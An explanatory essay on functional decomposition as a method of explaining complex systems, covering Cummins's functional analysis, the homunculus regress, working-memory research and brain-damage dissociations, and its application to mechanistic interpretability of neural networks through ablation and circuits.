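# Functional decomposition as a way of explaining how complex artificial systems think

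## Capacities, parts and artificial neural networks

Functional decomposition is a method for explaining how a complex system works. An investigator picks a task the system can do, such as adding two numbers or recognising a face, divides it into simpler jobs, and looks for the organised parts of the system that do them. Cognitive psychologists have studied human memory and perception this way since about 1960. Researchers now apply much the same method to artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, which engineers train on data instead of writing step by step.

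Functional decomposition is a way of explaining how a system does something. Watching the system succeed, however often, shows only that it can. In November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checked code. Most mathematicians would next want to know how the AI did it and whether it had developed new concepts, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. A patient reader can answer the mathematical part of that question from the proof, but the proof does not show what happened inside Claude while it produced those lines.

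### Capacities

A capacity is something a system can do under suitable conditions. The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, treats capacities as similar to ordinary dispositions such as solubility, but more complicated. To call salt soluble is to say that, other things being equal, it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Salt that never leaves the packet is still soluble. Likewise, a calculator in a drawer keeps its capacity to multiply, because it would return the right product if someone entered two numbers.

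Some capacities are hard to specify. Multiplication has a definition that determines the correct answer for any numbers, but Cummins points out that chess has no comparable definition. Strong players choose different moves in the same position, and one player may choose differently on another day, so no single rule for choosing a move in each position defines intelligent chess. Reasoning and conversation, which are among the capacities people most want to explain in AI systems, look more like chess than multiplication.

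Two systems can also share a capacity but exercise it in different ways. Cummins imagines two machines that multiply correctly. One uses the method of partial products taught at school, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. The repeated adder takes about twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12, while the time the school-method machine needs depends roughly on how many digits the multiplier has. Someone who knows only that the answers are right does not know how either machine works. The same difficulty arises with neural networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of these networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that two models with identical behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one by a robust method and the other by a shortcut that breaks in unfamiliar cases.

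Explaining a capacity is therefore different from predicting behaviour. Cummins's example is the tides, which people predicted from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation did not improve the predictions. People can also explain something without being able to predict it. Physicists understand the forces on a falling leaf well enough, but nobody can forecast its path. Similarly, an AI system's high test score may help its developer predict how well it will do on similar tasks, but it does not explain why.

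The history of a capacity does not explain how it works, either. The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives the example of episodic memory, the memory for particular events. An explanation of how children develop it will mention the maturing of brain regions such as the hippocampus and interactions between parents and children, whereas an explanation of how people encode such memories has to describe working parts, what they do and how they fit together. For a neural network, the history is its training. So far, researchers who study the insides of trained networks have mostly described the mechanisms they find, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) identifies how and why those mechanisms form as a rich opportunity for further work. The two inquiries can help each other, but a complete record of the training data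 would not by itself explain how the finished network adds numbers.

### Functions and parts

A functional decomposition of a drip coffee maker lists its jobs: heat the water, lift it to the top of the machine, spread it over the ground coffee, hold back the grounds, and keep the finished coffee warm. A structural decomposition lists its parts: a tank, a one-way valve, a narrow tube, an electric heating element, a basket with a filter, a hotplate, and a jug.

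The list of functions and the list of parts do not match item by item. A typical cheap coffee machine has no pump to lift the water. The heating element boils a little water in the tube, the valve stops that water from flowing back into the tank, and the bubbles push it upwards. The heater, valve and tube lift the water together. The heater also heats the water for brewing and warms the hotplate, so one part serves three functions.

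Both lists are correct, and neither follows from the other. The list of jobs would also fit a machine with a motorised pump, or a person with a kettle and a paper filter. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* makes the same point with a total artificial heart, which does the work of a human heart with quite different materials. Sometimes the component functions do not belong to separate parts at all. Cummins observes that a cook's capacity to bake a cake divides into simpler capacities, but that these are capacities of the whole cook. Functional analysis, which explains a capacity by simpler capacities and their organisation, can therefore begin before anyone has opened the machine. Matching a function to the part or parts that carry it out is a further step, called localization, and it needs its own evidence.

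### What a neural network is

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps. Its basic element is a unit, often called a neuron by loose analogy with brain cells. A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant) and applies a simple rule to the total. One common rule keeps positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a unit with inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and no constant has a total of 1 − 3 = −2, so its output is 0. If the second weight were 1, the output would be 4. Units form layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, has 307,200 of these neurons, and today's leading models have millions.

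The outputs of the units are called activations. Unlike weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every input. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Two numbers fix a point on a map, and a thousand numbers fix a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, where the arithmetic is the same. A direction in that space corresponds to a fixed mixture of units. For example, if a layer has only two units, with activations 10 and 5, its reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. This reading depends on both units, so it cannot be determined from either one alone.

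Directions matter because single units are often hard to interpret. A stock example is a neuron in an image-recognition model that responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported in October 2026 that Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, had since argued that the neuron detects pointed things, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. Even if that reading is correct, a network can spread one property over many units, and a direction may then capture what no single unit does. Researchers use the word feature for a pattern of activity that stands for some property of the input or the task.

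Engineers set a network's weights through training rather than by hand. They start with random weights, give the network an example, and measure how far its output is from the one they want. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights together. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the initial task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network may have capacities that no one set out to build in.

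Most current language models are transformers, a design in which a list of numbers for each token passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two stages. In the attention stage, the network computes how much weight each position in the text should give to the others (in models that generate text, to itself and earlier positions) and passes information between positions in those proportions. In "Anna lost her keys", the list for "her" can in this way take up information from "Anna". The second stage is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a block of ordinary units that works on each position separately. Neither stage overwrites the list; each adds its result to it. If *h* is the state of the lists when they enter a layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

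*h*′ = *h* + attention(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

and *h*″ goes on to the next layer. The running total is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can split the state at any layer into the original input plus the contribution of each earlier component. The attention stage splits further into several attention heads, which work in parallel and whose outputs also add up. Barez and colleagues report a rough division of labour, in which attention mainly moves and combines information across positions while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts.

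Units, heads and layers make up a neural network's structural decomposition, which engineers know completely because they designed it. They choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, but the algorithm by which the finished network does a sum or answers a question emerges as training adjusts the weights. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) put it in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, "No human wrote the blueprint". Researchers can read every weight exactly, repeat any run and change any number mid-calculation, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain, and still not understand the system. Cummins had noticed that even with earlier and simpler networks, a programmer could train one to do a task without any idea how to do it, and might afterwards have little idea how the network did it. Unlike the designer of a coffee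 maker, who can say why the valve is there, engineers have to investigate to learn what a particular weight is for.

### Ablation and mechanistic interpretability

Researchers can investigate a system by ablation, which means removing or silencing part of it to see what it can no longer do. In a neural network, they can set the output of a unit or an attention head to zero, or hold it at its average value, then run the rest of the calculation and compare the result with that of the intact network. They can also ablate a direction. In the two-unit layer above, the activations are (10, 5) and the reading along (0.6, 0.8) is 10, so the researcher subtracts 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8). That leaves (4, −3), whose reading along the direction is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. Restoring the original numbers fully reverses the ablation.

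Interpreting the result of an ablation takes more care than producing it. If someone removes the valve from the coffee maker and the water no longer reaches the top, the ablation shows that lifting the water depended on the valve in that machine. It doesn't show what the valve contributed, so it would be hasty to conclude that the valve is the pump.

Ablation is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, a research field that tries to explain trained neural networks by finding their internal mechanisms. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that humans can understand. They borrow Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where an analyst has the machine's instructions but not the programmer's readable code. Barez and colleagues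 count work as mechanistic only if it deals with the network's internals and supports claims about cause and effect by intervening on them. The second condition excludes a good deal of work, such as showing that a simple classifier can read the grammatical role of a word off a layer's activations. This shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it, and only changing those activations can test whether the output depends on them. When such tests succeed, researchers often describe the result as a circuit, a set of connected components that they propose as the mechanism of one behaviour.

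### Mental processing without assumptions about consciousness

Here, "thinking" and "mental processing" mean the information processing behind capacities such as reasoning and memory. Cognitive psychologists use the words similarly when they describe remembering as a series of operations that take in, store and retrieve information. This usage does not imply that a system is conscious. Cummins notes that psychologists who model the mind as a conventional computer program and those who model it as a neural network both assume that one can understand cognition without bringing in consciousness. He does not think this assumption removes the problem of consciousness, which he counts among the old puzzles that still trouble psychological explanation. A researcher could fully explain how a network multiplies without learning whether it has any experiences.

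Functional decomposition raises three questions. What must an investigator show before a list of simpler functions counts as an explanation of a capacity? Does a method developed for minds, brains and designed machines also work for artificial systems whose algorithms nobody designed? And where does it fail, either because a system has no separable parts or because humans cannot find or understand the parts it has?

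## Functional analysis: explaining a capacity by simpler capacities

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, gave what became the most prominent account of how simpler functions can explain a capacity. He argued that functions explain what a larger system can do, not why its parts exist. The heart's pumping, for example, helps explain an animal's capacity to circulate its blood. The philosophers of science Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel had read "the function of the heart is to circulate blood" as an attempt to explain why vertebrates have hearts. Cummins replied that this attempt fails because an artificial pump would circulate the blood too, so nobody can deduce from the circulation that there must be a heart.

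### Subsumption and analysis

A capacity needs explaining because only some things have it. Salt dissolves in water and sand does not, so there must be something special about salt. Cummins distinguishes two strategies for finding out what that is.

One strategy, subsumption, is to show that the behaviour follows from a general law. His example is the tendency of some objects to rise in water on their own. For instance, a swimmer might hold a sealed one-litre bottle with a mass of 600 grams at the bottom of a pool. By Archimedes' principle, water pushes a submerged object upwards with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces. A litre of water weighs about 9.8 newtons and the bottle about 5.9, so when the swimmer lets go, a net upward force of about 3.9 newtons makes the bottle rise. This explanation needs only laws that hold for every object and the fact that the bottle is less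 dense than water. It does not mention the bottle's parts or what they do.

The other strategy is analysis, which Cummins illustrates with an assembly line. The line can make the product because each worker or machine can do one of the tasks involved, and because doing those tasks in a certain order yields the product. More generally, analysis explains a disposition *d* by finding other dispositions *d*₁ … *d*ₙ, belonging to the system or its components, whose "programmed" exercise amounts to an exercise of *d*. By "programmed" Cummins means only that someone could write the organisation down as a program or flow chart, so the system need not involve a computer or a programmer.

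Circuit diagrams work the same way. Each symbol stands for any physical object with a certain capacity, whatever its material, and the lines show how the components connect. An engineer can see from the diagram how the capacities of the components together produce the capacity of the device.

A complete explanation uses both of the two strategies. Biologists explain what an organism can do by the capacities of its circulatory, digestive and nervous systems, and explain those in turn by the capacities of organs and smaller structures. Ideally, they continue until the remaining capacities are simple enough to explain by general laws, as with the bottle.

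### What it takes to have a function

Cummins defines functions in terms of the analytical strategy. In slightly simplified notation, a part *x* has the function of doing *F* in a system *s*, relative to an analysis *A* of the system's capacity to do *G*, if and only if:

- *x* can do *F* in *s*; and
- *A* is an appropriate and adequate explanation of how *s* can do *G*, and the capacity of *x* to do *F* is part of that explanation.

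In the standard example, *x* is the heart, *F* is pumping, *s* is the circulatory system and *G* is carrying food, oxygen and wastes around the body.

The requirement that *x* can do *F* in *s* ties functions to real abilities. Something must be able to pump in order to function as a pump, even though not everything that can pump functions as one. Ruth Millikan objected that a diseased heart may be unable to pump although pumping is clearly still its function. Cummins accepts that a part which has lost the capacity has lost the function. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* (Conley 2023) argues that he need not accept this, because "capable" always means capable under some conditions. A mechanic who calls a carburettor faulty but repairable means that it cannot mix air and fuel in the right ratio now, but could after a repair. Similarly, a failing heart can pump efficiently given medication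 or surgery, and its weakness matters because the circulation depends on it.

The words "relative to an analysis" mean that nothing has a function independently of an analysis. If an assembly line makes two products, welding may be a worker's function in making one of them and irrelevant to making the other. The system being analyzed need not have a function itself. A biologist can explain how a single-celled organism gets rid of excess water without supposing that the organism has a purpose.

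"Adequate" presumably means that the simpler capacities, organised as the analysis describes, would give the system its capacity to do *G*. "Appropriate" is harder to specify, and without it the definition would admit some odd functions.

### Three measures of explanatory interest

Cummins's test case is the noise of the circulatory system. Each part of the system makes its own sound, and together these sounds form a noise characteristic of all mammals. The heart makes the noise throb, and because it can beat at different rates, the noise can change tempo. All of this is true. Yet Cummins does not think it entitles anyone to say that the heart's function is to throb audibly. He proposes that the interest of an analysis depends on:

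- how much less sophisticated the analysing capacities are than the capacity they explain;
- how different in type they are from it; and
- how sophisticated the organisation is that combines them.

The measures go together, since a wide gap between the simple capacities and the complex one takes more organisation to close.

The analysis of the noise does badly on all of them. It explains a capacity to make sound by several capacities to make sound, and the only organisation it needs is that the parts sound at the same time. The analysis that mentions pumping does much better. Pushing fluid along a tube is simpler than supplying every tissue with oxygen and removing its waste, and it is a different kind of task. Pumping achieves this only with valves, branching vessels, lungs and thin-walled capillaries in the right arrangement. This is why "the heart functions as a pump" sounds right without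 any context. But Cummins says that if psychologists found a mental capacity that depended on hearing a regular thump, it would not even sound odd to call the heart a noise-maker in explaining that capacity.

The measures also show why the method appeals to people who study thinking. A bell and a synthesizer can make similar sounds, but the explanations differ, because the bell's sound depends mostly on its physical properties and hardly at all on organisation. When a capacity depends mostly on organisation, the material matters less. Cummins therefore argues that it is plausible that a person and a machine could solve the same problem for substantially the same reason.

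Cummins sets no threshold for talk of functions, which becomes gradually less apt as organisation matters less. He admits this may be "philosophically disappointing". A more serious limit is that the measures can be used to judge how interesting an analysis is, but not whether it is true. The psychologist John B. Watson analysed the ability to run a maze into a chain of conditioned responses, in which each response, or something the animal meets as a result, triggers the next. The responses are much simpler than the whole performance and their order matters, but the analysis proved, in Cummins's words, "of limited value".

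### Adding 36 and 59

Written addition does well on all three measures, and it is short enough to analyse completely. A child who adds 36 and 59 on paper writes one number under the other and follows a routine:

1. Start at the right-hand column.
2. Read the two digits in the column, and the carried 1 above them if there is one.
3. Recall what they add up to.
4. Write the last digit of that total under the column. If the total has two digits, write a 1 above the next column to the left.
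5. Move one column to the left and go back to step 2. If there are no more columns, copy down any carried 1 and stop.

In the right-hand column, 6 and 9 make 15, so the child writes 5 and carries 1. In the left-hand column, 3, 5 and the carried 1 make 9, so the answer is 95.

Step 3 still looks like addition on a smaller scale, but we can break it down into steps that involve no adding. Suppose the child uses a printed card instead of memory. The carry is never more than 1, because the largest possible column total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. A card with 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 lines therefore covers every pair of digits, with or without a carry. The line for 6 and 9 without a carry reads "write 5, carry 1", and the line for 3 and 5 with a carry reads "write 9, carry nothing". A clerk who had never heard of numbers could do the sum by comparing shapes with those on the card and copying them. The clerk would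 do just as well if someone replaced the ten digits, on both the card and the page, with arbitrary squiggles.

Comparing shapes still takes eyesight and some intelligence. A machine can avoid most of that by using binary notation, in which 36 is 100100 and 59 is 111011. Each column contains only 0s and 1s, so the card needs only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 lines, and two rules cover them all: write 1 if an odd number of the three marks are 1s, and carry 1 if at least two of them are. A few electrical switches can implement both rules. For 36 + 59 they produce 1011111, or 95. The laws of electricity explain why a switch opens or closes, so at this level subsumption replaces analysis.

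The whole system can add, though none of these components can, because of the way they fit together. If the clerk used the same card but worked from left to right, 3 and 5 would give 8, then 6 and 9 would give 5 with a carry. There would be no column left to carry it to, so the answer would be 85 instead of 95. The organisation also accounts for how much the system can do. The 200-line card works for numbers of any length, whereas a list of complete answers would need 10,000 lines to cover every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and would still not cover three-digit numbers.

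### The regress of inner agents

An old reason for removing understanding from the steps is to avoid a regress. If a theorist explains how people see by supposing that something in the head looks at pictures, they must then explain how that inner viewer sees. Adding a second viewer inside the first leaves the same problem. Philosophers call such an inner agent a homunculus, Latin for "little man". *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?* (Sober, 1982) compares the mistake to Molière's joke about a sleeping potion that works by its "dormative virtue", which is merely its power to put people to sleep.

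Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, told a deliberately absurd story about a little man who lives in the head and keeps a library. When someone intends to tie their shoes, the little man fetches a book on shoe-tying, reads the first instruction and presses a button labeled with it, and wheels, cogs and levers move the hand. Then he reads the next instruction. Fodor defended the story, arguing that its explanatory power lies in the instructions and that the little man only stands in for psychological faculties that nobody can yet specify. A theorist can also divide up the little man's work. Fodor imagined him phoning a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, whose workers have even narrower jobs, such as flexing the fingers of the left hand.

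Daniel Dennett gave this reply a stopping point. *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (Dennett, 1974) argued that psychology must not explain intelligence in terms of intelligence. His solution, set out in a 1978 book, is modelled on AI programming. *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008) quotes it and still endorses it as "basically right". A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions first divides the job among subsystems that evaluate, remember and so on. These subsystems are homunculi, or little men, but the programmer divides each into smaller and less clever ones, until the last need only pick the larger of two numbers when told to and can be replaced by a machine.

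The philosopher William Lycan illustrated the same idea with face recognition, an example described in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities* (Johnson, 2009). A viewpoint locator determines whether the face is in profile or looking straight ahead. An analyser encodes its features, a librarian compares the code with stored ones, and a public relations officer makes sure the system gives the right name. The analyser might consist of a projector that casts a grid on the face and a scanner that records each square as 0 or 1. The scanner needs a light meter, which in turn needs light-sensitive chemicals.

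The reply answers the charge that the regress can never end, because in written addition it does end. But it does not show that the regress ends for every capacity. Someone has to carry out each analysis, and the difficult part may lie in a component that nobody has analysed. Lycan's face recogniser, which he offered only as a possibility, contains such a component. The librarian does most of the recognising, since it has to match a new view of a face to an old record, but the detailed steps down to chemicals concern the scanner.

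Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, doubts that the parts have to be simpler. Scientists often ascribe one capacity to both a whole and its parts. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and, in an example Figdor takes from Sober, planets rotate partly because the nuclei of their atoms rotate. Similarly, in psychology, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto proposed a mathematical model of learning by prediction that they meant to apply both to whole animals and to assemblies of neurons. Figdor thinks such repetition is harmless if researchers have independent evidence and equations for deciding when something has the capacity.

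This is a good reason not to require simplicity of every explanation that mentions parts. But Figdor also grants that an explanation that gives a part the same capacity as the whole is incomplete until someone clarifies the capacity itself. An investigator who finds an adding component inside a calculator has learned something useful, where the adding happens, but still has to explain how the component adds, and that requires simpler parts.

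John Searle objects to the bottom level of the analysis. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he argues that dividing homunculi into stupider ones does not remove the homunculus fallacy, because a physical process counts as computation only if someone interprets it that way. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he accepts that this is no problem for commercial computers, which people design, program and buy to compute. The brain has no such user, so on his view anyone who treats it as a computer has tacitly assumed a homunculus.

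The example of the clerk with the squiggles shows that Searle is partly right. The clerk's marks are a sum only because other people read them as numbers, and somebody who could add must have drawn up the card. Functional analysis explains how the clerk reliably gets from one set of marks to another, and no step of that explanation needs an interpreter. What makes the marks stand for numbers is a separate question, which the analysis is not meant to answer and which dividing the clerk into smaller clerks would not settle. Searle's argument therefore does not refute the reply to the regress as an account of how a process works, but it does show that the reply is not an account of meaning.

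Dennett has since changed his mind about how the homunculi are organised. He had described them as a committee, which suggested an orderly bureaucracy with clear lines of reporting. He now thinks that neurons compete for energy, raw materials and influence, and that he had stopped the regress "at least one step too early". If he is right, an analysis of the brain may end in mechanisms organised more like a market than like the clerk's routine.

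### Do functions depend on the analyst's interests?

On Cummins's definition, which functions there are depends partly on which capacities investigators choose to analyse. Critics find this too permissive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and acts as a one-way valve. The dirt contributes to the pipe's capacity to control the flow of liquid, so it seems to have a function, even though it got there by accident.

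One reply, based on the three measures, is that the analysis has little interest because blocking liquid is neither much simpler than controlling its flow nor very different in type. The encyclopedia notes that critics have found this answer somewhat vague. It also gives the dirt a low score without ruling it out. The philosopher Paul Davies proposed a stricter condition, that an effect counts as a function only if it belongs to a hierarchically organised system and contributes to a higher-level capacity. The heartbeat also makes the breastbone vibrate, but the vibration is not a function because it contributes to no larger capacity of the circulatory system or the body.

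Another way to exclude accidents is to look at a part's history. McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, proposes that an effect is a function only if it helped, through natural selection or design, to bring about the present features of the part that has it. Cummins had argued that pigeons' wings would still have the function of enabling flight even if flying stopped helping pigeons survive. McClamrock answers that only past contributions count. Wings probably first spread because they helped regulate temperature, but selection for flight later shaped their size and muscles.

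This rule excludes the dirt, but a plumber who wants to know why water flows only one way through the pipe has to mention the dirt, however it got there. McClamrock accepts Cummins's main point, that functional analysis explains what a system can do now. The two accounts conflict less if, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has argued, "function" has different uses in different inquiries. Physiologists ask what a part contributes, while evolutionary biologists ask why organisms have it.

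Functional analysis also depends on the investigator's interests only in a limited way. The investigator chooses whether to explain circulation or noise, but once they choose circulation, the facts determine whether the heart's pumping contributes to it. The investigator's interests cannot give the appendix that role. Whether a capacity deserves an analysis at all remains a matter of judgement.

### How possibly and how actually

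Many analyses can fit the same capacity. Someone might add 36 and 59 by rounding, so that 36 + 60 = 96 and 96 − 1 = 95. Another person might add the tens and units separately, getting 80 and 15, a small child might count up from 59, and a machine might work in binary. All of them reach 95. Each procedure gives what philosophers of science call a how-possibly explanation, an account of how a system could do the task. A how-actually explanation describes how a particular system does it.

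Behaviour can help show which method a person is using. Someone who forgets to carry in the written method gets 85, while someone who rounds up and forgets to subtract gets 96. Timing can distinguish counting from written addition, much as it distinguished Cummins's two multiplying machines. But such evidence soon stops distinguishing between methods. A person who plainly works column by column may recall that 6 and 9 make 15, or may quickly work it out from 6 + 10.

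The steps a person takes in doing a task also need not correspond to components of the brain. Atkinson (1998), in *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology*, discusses an example from Cummins's later work, multiplying 27 by 32. The task divides into steps such as multiplying 2 by 7 and adding 5 and 1, but these steps, like the cook's, belong to the whole person. Atkinson warns against assuming a separate component for every capacity. For example, people can perceive espresso machines, coffee cups and cakes, but there is abundant evidence that they do not have a separate perceptual system for each.

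More than one analysis may be true of the same system. Psychologists have proposed three routes by which a listener can immediately repeat a spoken word, any one of which would be enough to produce the response. One of them goes through the recognition of familiar words. If the psychologists are right, we should not expect a single route to explain this capacity.

Cummins was modest about what an analysis alone can show. He wrote that the mathematical theory of simple machines provides "diverse analyses" of sophisticated tasks into unsophisticated ones, which show how, "in principle", a brain made of simple components could have sophisticated capacities. One possible way is enough to refute anyone who thinks no mechanism could do such things, but it doesn't show how a particular child, brain or computer adds. By 1983 Cummins called analysis only the first step. The second, as the Internet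 Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is to show that a physical structure in the system realises the capacities in the analysis, which means matching the functions to parts.

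## Matching functions to causally organised parts

The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described how scientists usually match component functions to the parts of a real system. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen, in *Understanding non-modular functionality*, call this probably the most developed account of such strategies. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Separate the different things the system does, and choose one of them as the phenomenon to explain.
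2. Divide the task into simpler operations that together would be enough to produce the phenomenon.
3. Divide the system into parts.
4. Match the operations to the parts that carry them out.
5. If they do not match, revise the list of operations, the list of parts or the description of the phenomenon, and try again.

Common sense and earlier theories guide the first attempt to match functions to parts, so revision is normal. Someone who expected a pump in the cheap coffee maker would have to revise the list of parts and treat the heater, valve and tube as a unit. The procedure suits systems that Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable, in which components interact strongly within each part and weakly between parts.

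Sometimes modellers misconceive the phenomenon they are trying to explain. In a 1993 study by the psychologist D. A. Baldwin, an experimenter looked into one of two buckets, each with an unfamiliar object inside, and said "modi". Young children who later had to pick out the modi tended to choose the object from that bucket. Psychologists concluded that children learn words by working out what a speaker is referring to, and built models of this ability. In 2011 Samuelson and colleagues varied the experiment and found that cues to the speaker's intention were neither necessary nor sufficient for learning the word. A consistent location shared by the object and its name seemed to matter instead. A commenter on the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf's blog post *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* describes both studies and argues that the earlier modellers had misunderstood what they were modelling.

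### A store for speech sounds

Research on working memory illustrates the whole procedure. Working memory is the capacity to keep a small amount of information in mind while using it. A common measure is digit span, the longest list of digits a person can repeat in order. From 1960, several theorists claimed that the short-term memory behind digit span is also a general workspace for thinking. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024) recall in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* that, as far as they could see, nobody had investigated this claim systematically before Baddeley and Hitch did in 1974.

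Baddeley and Hitch gave people letters or digits to remember, then a reasoning or comprehension task, and then asked them to recall the letters or digits. If both tasks depend on the same system, people should do worse at them together than separately. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* reports that a load of three items impaired neither recall nor the other task. This suggested that one component stored the items while another did the reasoning. The result is not conclusive by itself, since a single system with enough spare capacity might also handle both tasks.

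In the model that grew out of these experiments, the phonological loop holds verbal material, the visuospatial sketchpad holds visual and spatial material, and the episodic buffer, added later, combines both kinds of material with long-term memories. The loop consists of a passive store for speech sounds and a process of silent rehearsal, which refreshes the store and turns written items into sounds.

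Behavioural experiments supported this division of the loop. People recall similar-sounding letters, such as B, D and P, less accurately than letters that sound different, presumably because the sounds get confused in the store. They also recall long words less well than short ones, which fits the idea that long words take longer to rehearse. This word-length effect disappears when people repeat an irrelevant word aloud to block rehearsal, a technique called articulatory suppression. The effect of similar sounds also disappears for letters people read, but not for those they hear, as the model predicts if only read letters need rehearsal to reach the store.

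Evidence about the physical parts came from people with brain damage. Baddeley and the neuropsychologist Giuseppe Vallar studied a patient known as PV, who had had a left-hemisphere stroke. According to *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, PV did badly on tests of short-term memory, such as digit span, but normally on tests of long-term memory and general cognitive ability. Similar sounds affected her recall of consonants she heard but not of consonants she read. Neither word length nor articulatory suppression made any difference. She could recite the alphabet about as fast as other people, so slow speech did not explain these results. Baddeley and Vallar suspected that she did not rehearse because rehearsal would only have put the words into a defective store.

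Another patient, JB, had a tumour removed at the age of 24 from the left parietal region, towards the back of the brain. Afterwards she could repeat only two or three items, although *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory* describes her speech, comprehension and intelligence as normal. By 2019 researchers had identified around 20 patients of this kind with damage to the supramarginal gyrus, in the lower part of the left parietal lobe, which suggested that the proposed store was located there.

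### Single and double dissociations

PV's poor digit span and normal long-term memory are a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one function and spares another. Such evidence can mislead because one task may be harder than the other. Suppose repeating a list of digits takes eight units of some general mental resource and understanding a word takes three. A stroke that leaves a patient with five units will impair their digit span and spare their comprehension, even though both tasks draw on the same resource.

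A double dissociation is stronger evidence than a single one, because damage to one shared resource could not produce both patterns of impairment. *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients* compares nine patients who had poor verbal short-term memory with a patient known as HS. The nine were better at understanding and producing single words, while HS was better at repeating sequences of digits, words and letters. This counts against the theory that poor short-term memory is merely a result of trouble with perceiving, understanding or producing words, because HS had more of that trouble but remembered sequences better. The contrast was not perfectly clean, because two of the nine, including JB, had mild speech problems.

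Even a clean double dissociation, in which each of two functions can fail while the other still works, doesn't prove that they depend on entirely separate parts. A coffee maker can use the same heater to brew coffee and to keep it warm. If a valve breaks, the machine stops brewing but the hotplate still works. If the hotplate comes loose from the heater, the machine still brews but the coffee goes cold.

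A double dissociation also leaves open what the damaged part does. *The phonological store of working memory*, a critique of the idea of a passive store, points out that patients like PV perform much as healthy people do under articulatory suppression, so they may have lost the ability to use speech planning to hold a list together. PV's normal speaking speed is evidence against a general difficulty with articulation, but not against this narrower one. The critique also attributes the standard effects in healthy people to perception and articulation. If it is right, no part of the brain is a passive store for speech sounds, and psychologists need to revise their list of functions rather than keep searching for the store.

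Other researchers accept separate stores but draw the boundaries elsewhere. The domain-specific model in *White Matter Correlates of Domain-Specific Working Memory* has one store for speech sounds, one for meanings and one for written forms, and brain damage can impair each one separately. Other models have no separate stores and treat working memory as the active part of long-term memory. Hitch and colleagues find more similarities than differences among the competing models, and broad agreement on the phenomena the models have to explain. This agreement means that researchers cannot choose between the models on the basis of the main phenomena alone.

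A more general worry is that double dissociations are too easy to find. Weiskopf's *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* cites a 2001 review by van Orden, Pennington and Stone, which gathered evidence that, for any two supposed cognitive functions, some pattern of brain damage can dissociate them. If so, a dissociation alone cannot show that a psychologist has divided the mind correctly. Recovery is a further complication, since JB had severe language problems after her operation and then recovered most of her language, so her brain may no longer have been a normal brain with one part missing.

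### Mechanisms

The claim that a part of the brain stores speech sounds is a claim about a mechanism. Philosophers of science roughly agree on what a mechanism is. Povich's *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology* defines it as an organised collection of entities and activities that produces, underlies or maintains a phenomenon. Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a heap. A clock stops if its parts are rearranged, whereas a pile of sand has the same mass however its grains are arranged.

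Povich's example is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between two neurons, which contributes to learning and memory. It works as follows:

1. The sending neuron releases a chemical, glutamate, which binds to NMDA receptors on the receiving neuron and exposes a channel in its membrane.
2. As long as the receiving neuron is inactive, a magnesium ion blocks the channel.
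3. Frequent signals, acting through a different set of receptors called AMPA receptors, activate the receiving neuron, and the magnesium ion leaves.
4. Calcium enters through the open channel and starts a series of chemical reactions. These produce more AMPA receptors, which strengthens the connection.

Each entity has a specific activity, and the order matters. If calcium could enter before the receiving neuron became active, the connection would strengthen under the wrong conditions. The theory of the phonological store is much less specific. It gives a function and an approximate location, but doesn't identify the cells that hold the sounds or explain how they do it.

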